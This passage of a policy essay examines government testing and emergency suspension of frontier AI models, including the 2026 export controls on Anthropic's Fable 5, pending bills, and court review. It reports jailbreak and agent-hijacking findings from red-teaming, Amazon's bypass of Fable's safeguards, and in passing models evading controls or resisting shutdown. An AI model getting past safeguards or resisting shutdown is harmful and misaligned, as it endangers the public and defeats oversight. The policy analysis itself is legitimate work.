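The closest American counterpart is CAISI, which does some testing like the FDA's but lacks its legal powers. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This is useful because testing only the filtered product shows how good the filters are, but very little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

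CAISI's earlier work shows what its testers can contribute. In 2025 OpenAI gave them early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two security flaws that looked harmless on their own but, combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The same year CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. With a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. That comparison could be very useful to buyers, and neither company would have published it.

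Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. It tests models for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and pays experts to attack their safeguards. By late 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it attacked. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the institute, the US government and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

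Neither body can refuse a release, and a developer can stop cooperating at any time. Most developers do cooperate and fix what the testers find, so the arrangement works well for faults that a company wants to fix. It is much less useful to the government when a fix would delay the launch.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left this arrangement voluntary but moved much of the authority to the intelligence services. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted.

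A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are companies the government helps to choose. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition after the White House shortened the period.

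The order sets no pass mark, no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and no procedure for cases where the testers are still worried after 30 days. The Brennan Center reads the voluntary terms as letting the developer release the model anyway, at the risk of a legal and financial backlash. Because the tests are classified, a researcher at Tern without a security clearance might not be able to find out whether the model she is training will be covered.

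The order also bars using its testing section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

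Security officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. The administration had approved a list, submitted by Anthropic, of 111 organisations that were to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

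The immediate cause was a call from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At about one o'clock the next afternoon, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5.21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had shut off both models for everyone.

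The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, giving the administration's side, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's source said the government had given no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw a product over a danger nobody had described to it.

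Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, which it can send without warning or public consultation to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter's wording and was more doubtful. One regulation that Commerce cited covers military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

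A more basic question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as a release. The government could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The essay argues that this is a considerable stretch, because the rules exempt ordinary compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

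Commerce eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

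The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". For 18 days, then, a frontier developer in the United States had legally needed government approval, although no statute had set up a process for granting it.

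### Necessary intervention, or licensing without rules

The case for such a fast and broad order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Fable's safeguards were all that kept this ability from the public, and a respected company reported a way round them, attacks could have happened while officials investigated. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* summarises the argument well as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

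Most of the evidence published since the order counts against it. Amazon's technique got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and says that all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw the Amazon report through Anthropic, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. The government hasn't published evidence of anything worse.

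None of this was clear on the afternoon of 12 June, so a pause of a few days would be easy to defend, but the lack of any standard is harder to justify. Anthropic couldn't know how resistant to jailbreaks Fable had to be, and officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Commerce never explained publicly what had changed by 30 June. Sexton (2026) also points out in *Check Before Launch* that the order came from officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. The government's own testers therefore had little to do with its most important decision about a model.

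Critics say the result is a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the best evidence, which comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law or letter had required OpenAI to wait. Hashim and colleagues gave no evidence of this kind for their remark about the administration's current approach. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing under the June order but declined to publish it.

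Some also suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had fought the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, since he considers it similar to Fable. But the source he cites compares how well the two models write software, which doesn't show that they are equally good at attacking it. An administration official told Axios that other models had not passed the bar set by Mythos. That may be true, but because the standard is secret, Anthropic and other outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it equally.

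### Two bills that would create an agency review

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the government much stronger investigative powers. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Developers who deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

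Under the bill, government testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would, then give the developer a formal report on the risks. The developer would have to take part in order to deploy the model, but the model wouldn't have to pass any test. A developer that handed over everything could still launch after a terrible report. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had a way to stop a model but no set procedure for testing it.

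Hawley and Blumenthal treat the programme partly as research for a later law. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing before setting permanent rules is reasonable if nobody yet knows what standard AI systems should have to meet, although the public would have no veto in the meantime.

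The Sanders–Casar bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That development could then resume under the agency's rules. This is the closest the plan comes to a permit scheme, but the summary doesn't specify what a developer would file, what standard it would have to meet or how long the agency could take.

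The agency would monitor models throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who evaded the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Penalties that severe require a clear definition of superintelligence, but the definition is unclear. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, and a prosecutor could argue that some models now on sale already qualify. Delay would also matter more than at the FDA, because the pause would continue while the agency wrote its rules.

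The table compares these schemes with the FDA.

| Body or scheme | Access to records and models | Can it refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | Compulsory | Yes |
| CAISI | By agreement | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No |
| June 2026 executive order | By agreement | No |
| Commerce export controls, as used in June 2026 | No set procedure | It blocked access by foreign nationals, on disputed authority |
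| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Agency would monitor frontier systems | Superintelligence banned; rules for other models still to come |

### Delay and shortage of staff

Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, wants compulsory review with a power to block, and considers CAISI an obvious body to do it. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, disagrees. He argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers release new models every few months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

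That comparison is a bit unfair, since designing and building an airliner takes years anyway. But the FDA's timetable would be too slow as well. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, so under a ten-month review the first model would still have been under review when its successor was ready. Sexton admits that agencies can take years or even decades, and he proposes making decisions temporary and reversible and giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first. These measures would help if an agency wrongly refused a model, but they would do little to shorten the wait for a harmless model in a long queue.

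The length of the queue for review depends on how many staff the agency has. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton thinks is too small to assess models systematically. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computing. If 30 of them tested models and each review took ten people two months, CAISI could do 18 reviews a year, but would have nobody left to check models already on sale. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Castro also wants Congress to give CAISI more money, but for voluntary testing.

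Money alone wouldn't be enough, because other parts of the government have been losing the people they need. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies in charge of the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. If an approval law took effect before the specialised agency had hired its reviewers, it would lead to long delays or superficial approvals, and companies would press for the superficial approvals.

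### Political pressure and capture

Castro's other main worry is that approval would become political. He argues that once companies need permission to release a model, they will compete to please officials as well as to build good models. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have delayed all of Anthropic's releases. He wrote this while the White House was still considering its executive order. Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a statute could at least attach rules to it. That reply is strong because in June the government pulled a model from the market without any approval law.

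But a statute wouldn't remove the danger of political interference, and could make such interference easier by replacing a shaky use of export law with a routine power over every model. Sexton concedes that future administrations could abuse an agency's authority, as could the present one. Congress could make abuse harder by adding safeguards that didn't apply to the June order: a fixed term for the agency's head, a requirement to publish reasons, and a rule that only the staff who reviewed the evidence can sign a refusal.

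Pressure can also come from the companies under review. Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, sometimes through bribery but more often through habit, dependence and officials' hope of a later job in the industry. It can begin with a sensible reform. In 1992, for example, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. Reviews got faster, and companies now pay most of the cost of reviewing drugs.

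In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Asked whether one trial was good enough to serve as the main evidence that it worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely its staff had worked with the manufacturer. Raw data and independent experts were not enough to prevent this. The committee did make the disagreement public, which secret AI tests could not do.

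AI testers may be even more dependent on the companies they test. As part of the June settlement, Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside the evaluators. On its present budget, CAISI could hardly test the largest models without such help. But an agency that might have to refuse a company's next model shouldn't rely on that company for the computers needed to test it. It would be safer to fund testing through fees that Congress sets and every developer must pay than to rely on help from one applicant.

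Castro's objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. An American agency can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Anthropic's own tests support his objection, since Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the exploit that got Fable withdrawn. Approval would do most good where American models are well ahead, because a refusal then keeps a capability from becoming available for a while. An agency would need to compare each applicant's model with what attackers can already get, and withdraw restrictions that no longer achieve anything.

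The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Those safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June. They would help less if an agency captured by the industry approved too much, because developers challenge only refusals.

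## Review by a court, and how it compares with an agency

A right to go to court can mean that a judge rules before the government acts, or that a judge reviews the action afterwards. If the judge rules first, the Commerce Department must file a case before it can take Tern's model off the market, and customers keep using the model until the ruling. If the judge reviews afterwards, Commerce orders Tern to stop, Tern obeys, and the judge later considers whether the order was lawful. Later review takes less technical knowledge and gives Tern a smaller chance of winning, because the judge mostly has to decide whether officials had a defensible reason for thinking the model was dangerous, rather than whether it was.

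American law already uses both courts and agencies for advance review. Antitrust officials who want to stop a merger before it closes have to persuade a federal judge. Judges also rule on search warrants and surveillance orders in advance, though usually after hearing only the government. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug on its own authority, and it is then up to the company to sue. The main federal AI proposals differ over whether officials need a judge's permission to stop a model, but none would make a developer ask a judge for permission to release one.

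### What judges can add, and what they lack

A federal judge keeps her job for life, so a president who dislikes a developer can't sack her for ruling in its favour. She also has to explain her decision in writing and hear both sides, which catches mistakes. In August 2026 a judge found that the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the company's technology works. The company could easily have cleared this up if officials had given it the chance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

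Courts also have rules of evidence. Before an expert can testify at a trial, the judge must be satisfied that the expert's methods are reliable, for example that other specialists can test them and that their error rate is known. Few AI safety tests have a known error rate, so a strict judge might exclude the evidence Commerce needed. Judges relax these rules in emergency hearings, which makes a quick order possible but also lets in weak evidence.

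A judge usually has a few law clerks and no engineers, and she decides the case the parties bring her. If Commerce never asked for Tern's logs, she wouldn't learn that Tern's software had cut off nine of the 40 attempts after two hours. Her part is largely over once she has ruled, but Tern may keep changing the model every few weeks.

Judges can narrow this gap by appointing their own experts. Federal rules let a judge choose a neutral specialist and give her a question to answer, and both sides can cross-examine her. In Tern's case, a professor of computer security could rerun the nine attempts and report to the court. This can be slow. In 1996 a federal judge in Alabama appointed four scientists to advise on whether silicone breast implants caused disease, and about two years passed before they reported that the evidence didn't show that the implants did. Experts can also monitor compliance.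 After the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, three software specialists with access to the company's source code did this for years.

For an AI emergency, a court would need a list of independent experts with security clearances before the case began. CAISI's testers would be an obvious choice, but they work for the Commerce Department, which would be one of the parties.

### Anthropic's draft bill

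Anthropic has pitched Congress a bill under which a judge would decide first. The company doesn't appear to have published the full text, so outsiders know it only through press accounts of a copy Politico obtained. According to Business Today, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's controls.

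Evaluators registered with Commerce would assess developers periodically. An evaluator who found such a danger would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce would then have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could halt a model independently.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the bill would regulate Anthropic, which drafted it. Any developer would rather have the government prove its case before sales stop. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the conditions for intervening are narrow and that developers could pay their own evaluators, which it considers a conflict of interest. Under the bill, that pay could not depend on the results. The experts it quotes called for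 stronger AI regulation in general before anyone had reported the draft, so they weren't judging this bill.

The complaint about high thresholds applies almost equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures, but the Act lists more dangers. For example, the government could suspend a model that helped someone make nerve gas, while press accounts of Anthropic's draft don't mention chemical weapons.

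An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The June export controls are a better argument for the draft, because Commerce imposed them without publishing its evidence. Under the draft, officials would have had to show Amazon's findings to a judge, and Anthropic could have replied that eight other models could do the same thing. Anthropic obviously has an interest in such a rule, but it would also protect the company's competitors, including any that a future president disliked.

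### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act first. Under section 8 of the July U.S. House text, the secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Tern would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that there is no time for it. The order takes effect when Tern receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It can be narrow, for instance covering only certain customers or only versions without a particular safeguard. Violating it can cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

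Tern would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In government contracting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

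To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary needs a full written finding and a final order. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. Tern can't go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, unless it claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions court review but not this restriction. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, it seems that no court would ever rule on whether the provisional order had been justified.

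Another clause makes section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls, but officials could still claim a different ground, such as ordinary national security. Trahan's rewrite may change any of these provisions.

### One emergency under both designs

Suppose Tern has grown enough to count as a very large developer, the only kind that the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers assess. On day 0 an evaluator concludes that Tern's model, already on sale, can take over the control systems of a regional electricity network. The evaluator takes the full 72 hours allowed to report this. Tern thinks the evaluator is wrong and keeps selling the model.

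The table shows what could happen next. The press accounts of Anthropic's draft give no deadline for the judge, so days 5 and 7 in that column are optimistic guesses.

| Day | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Commerce receives the report and prepares a case; the model stays on sale | Commerce receives the report; the Secretary serves a provisional order and Tern withdraws the model |
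| 5 | Commerce files its case, and Tern replies | Tern requests a hearing |
| 7 | The judge suspends the model or refuses to | The model is still off sale |
| 35 | Tern or Commerce may be appealing | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing; a final order can follow at once |
| 36 | | Tern can ask a court to review the orders |
| 46 | | Last day for the court to set a timetable |
| 125 | | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

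If the evaluator is wrong, perhaps because the test network still had its factory passwords, Tern loses little more than legal fees under the draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be off sale from day 3 to day 35. If the model earns $20 million a day, Tern would lose $640 million, and section 8 provides no compensation. Tern could also ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. If Tern asked on day 5 and the Secretary agreed on day 19, the loss would fall to $320 million.

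If the evaluator is right, delay is what costs money. Say that each day on sale carries a 1% chance of an attack causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is then $100 million a day, so waiting for the judge from day 3 to day 7 costs $400 million, which the FRONTIER Act avoids. (Both designs lose $300 million before that if the evaluator takes the full 72 hours to report.)

Let *p* be the probability that the evaluator is right. Acting first leads to smaller losses on average when 400*p* is greater than 640(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 62%. If Tern can get a mistaken order withdrawn by day 19, the threshold falls to about 44%. The inputs are invented, but the comparison depends as much on how fast somebody corrects a mistaken order as on how fast the government can issue an order.

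The arithmetic also leaves out who is harmed. A mistaken suspension mostly hurts Tern and its customers, while a mistaken delay hurts people who may never have heard of Tern. A reckless developer could also use the delay to publish the model's weights, and after that no order would help much. Federal judges can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, before hearing the other side. The press accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's draft allows this, but if it does, most of the delay could disappear.

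### How courts check an agency's decision

Once the Secretary had issued a final order, Tern could win in court only by showing that the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". This is the usual American test for agency decisions. A judge applying it checks whether officials considered the important evidence and gave reasons that follow from it, not whether she would have suspended the model herself.

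Courts can overturn government decisions under this test. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. Similarly, a judge could reject an order against Tern if Commerce had relied on attacks carried out with the model's filters off and ignored results showing that the filters stopped them. But in another 1983 case, about nuclear waste, the court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Most disputes about dangerous AI capabilities would involve predictions of that kind.

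Judges defer much less on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a rule, dating from 1984, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion in clear terms.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Suppose Commerce suspended Tern's model because criminals might learn to misuse it within eight months. A judge would probably defer to Commerce on how likely they are to learn, since that is a technical prediction. But she would decide for herself whether a danger eight months away is "impending", which is a question of law. If Congress wants the experts to settle such questions, it should give the agency power to define the terms, or put a number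 of months in the statute.

Court review also does little to catch wrongful approvals. A member of the public who thinks the agency approved a dangerous model has to show that the decision harms her in particular. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who brought it couldn't show this. In a 1985 case, prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs, and the FDA had refused. The court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Tern's neighbours would therefore struggle to get a court to review a secretary's failure to suspend the model, even if the evaluator had warned of an attack.

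### Free speech and prior restraint

Restrictions on releasing a model may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts hardly ever allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

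Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat releasing an AI model as speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks they should, because models represent their developers' views and choices and give users countless ways to express themselves. Just after the June export controls, it objected that one official could suppress an entire model. But in a 2025 case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" that the company's chatbot output is speech, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The ruling came early in the case, and she allowed the defendants to make the argument again.

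The closest precedent is a case about encryption software. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export such software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court could rule again. A developer that publishes its model's weights is doing something like what Bernstein did, but programmers read source code to learn how something works, and hardly anyone could learn that from a list of a trillion weights. Selling access to a model on a private server is even less like publishing.

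If courts did treat a release as speech, an approval law would have to deal with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have passed the film, but he won anyway, because the procedure gave too little protection to films that they refused. The Supreme Court required three safeguards:

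- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, so that the exhibitor doesn't have to sue.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Anthropic's draft appears to meet at least the first two, because Commerce would carry the burden and the model would stay on sale until the judge ruled. Section 8 would do badly, because Tern would have to bring the case itself, and could do so only after a hearing inside the department. The model could be off the market for weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. A law that required approval before every release would be even more vulnerable if it set no deadline for a decision.

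However, in 2002 the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s safeguards don't apply to a permit scheme that doesn't depend on what people say, such as one for large gatherings in Chicago's parks. Commerce could reply that it was stopping Tern's model because of what the model does to electricity networks, not because of any message. That argument seems right for a model that breaks into networks by itself, but it is less convincing for one that explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger then comes from what the model says.

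Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by combining the two designs. The Secretary could suspend a model at once, but the order would end after seven days unless Commerce persuaded a judge to extend it. In Tern's emergency, a mistaken order would last from day 3 to day 10 and cost $140 million. On the same assumptions as before, the combined design would be cheaper than waiting for the judge whenever the evaluator was more than about 26% likely to be right.

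### The Anthropic supply-chain cases

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how judges handle official claims about AI risk, though it is only a partial guide because it concerned what the government buys rather than what a developer may release. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In February and March 2026, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts, with opposite results.

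In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, within a month of the first announcement (FedScoop, *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*). On 27 August, after the government had filed the documents behind its decision, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The introduction to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls those documents a "slim" record.

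The only justification for the designation was a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The official assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond a statute that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

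The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

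On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. This statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the designation against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

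The different wording explains much of the conflict, and the majority in Washington accepted that Lin had reasonably found that Anthropic had no hostile motive. But the courts also treated similar evidence differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's caution. Lin saw it as a reason to doubt that Anthropic posed any special risk, because every other developer's model is a black box too. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which Lin considered retaliatory, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute.

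Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the government, argues against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees that officials can't end judicial review by mentioning national security, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for declaring the supplier a security risk.

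Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Washington designation remains in force, and contractors have to comply with it.

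Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would send disputes to the district court in Washington. Appeals from that court go to the D.C. Circuit, whose deference to officials may therefore matter more for future AI suspensions than Lin's scepticism. Anthropic's draft would limit the effect of that deference by requiring Commerce to produce its evidence before acting, so it could not rely on a memo written afterwards.

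Section 8 preserves claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly preserve the claim Anthropic won on in California, that officials had used their power to punish a critic. Courts usually require very clear wording before they read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so Tern might get an early hearing. But it would first have to argue over whether the court could hear the claim.

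### Court and agency compared

The table compares a court that decides first with an agency that decides first and answers to a court later.

| | Court decides first | Agency decides, court checks later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for a temporary order, if the law allows one; otherwise days or weeks | Hours to stop a model, but weeks or months to correct a mistake |
| Expertise | What the parties and any appointed experts supply | Its own engineers, if Congress pays for them |
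| Independence | Judges have life tenure and no stake in the product | The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure |
| Ability to investigate | Only what the parties raise | Can seek out problems, if the law lets it demand logs and inspect models |
| Accountability | Written reasons and appeals, but voters can't remove a judge | Congress and the president can intervene; courts mostly hear challenges to refusals |

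How much each row matters depends on the decision. Routine approvals need expertise and investigation most. The district court in Washington has 15 full-time judgeships and a full load of other cases, so it would be poorly suited to reviewing every safety case from every developer. An agency could assign the same staff each time, and they could notice when a company changed its methods.

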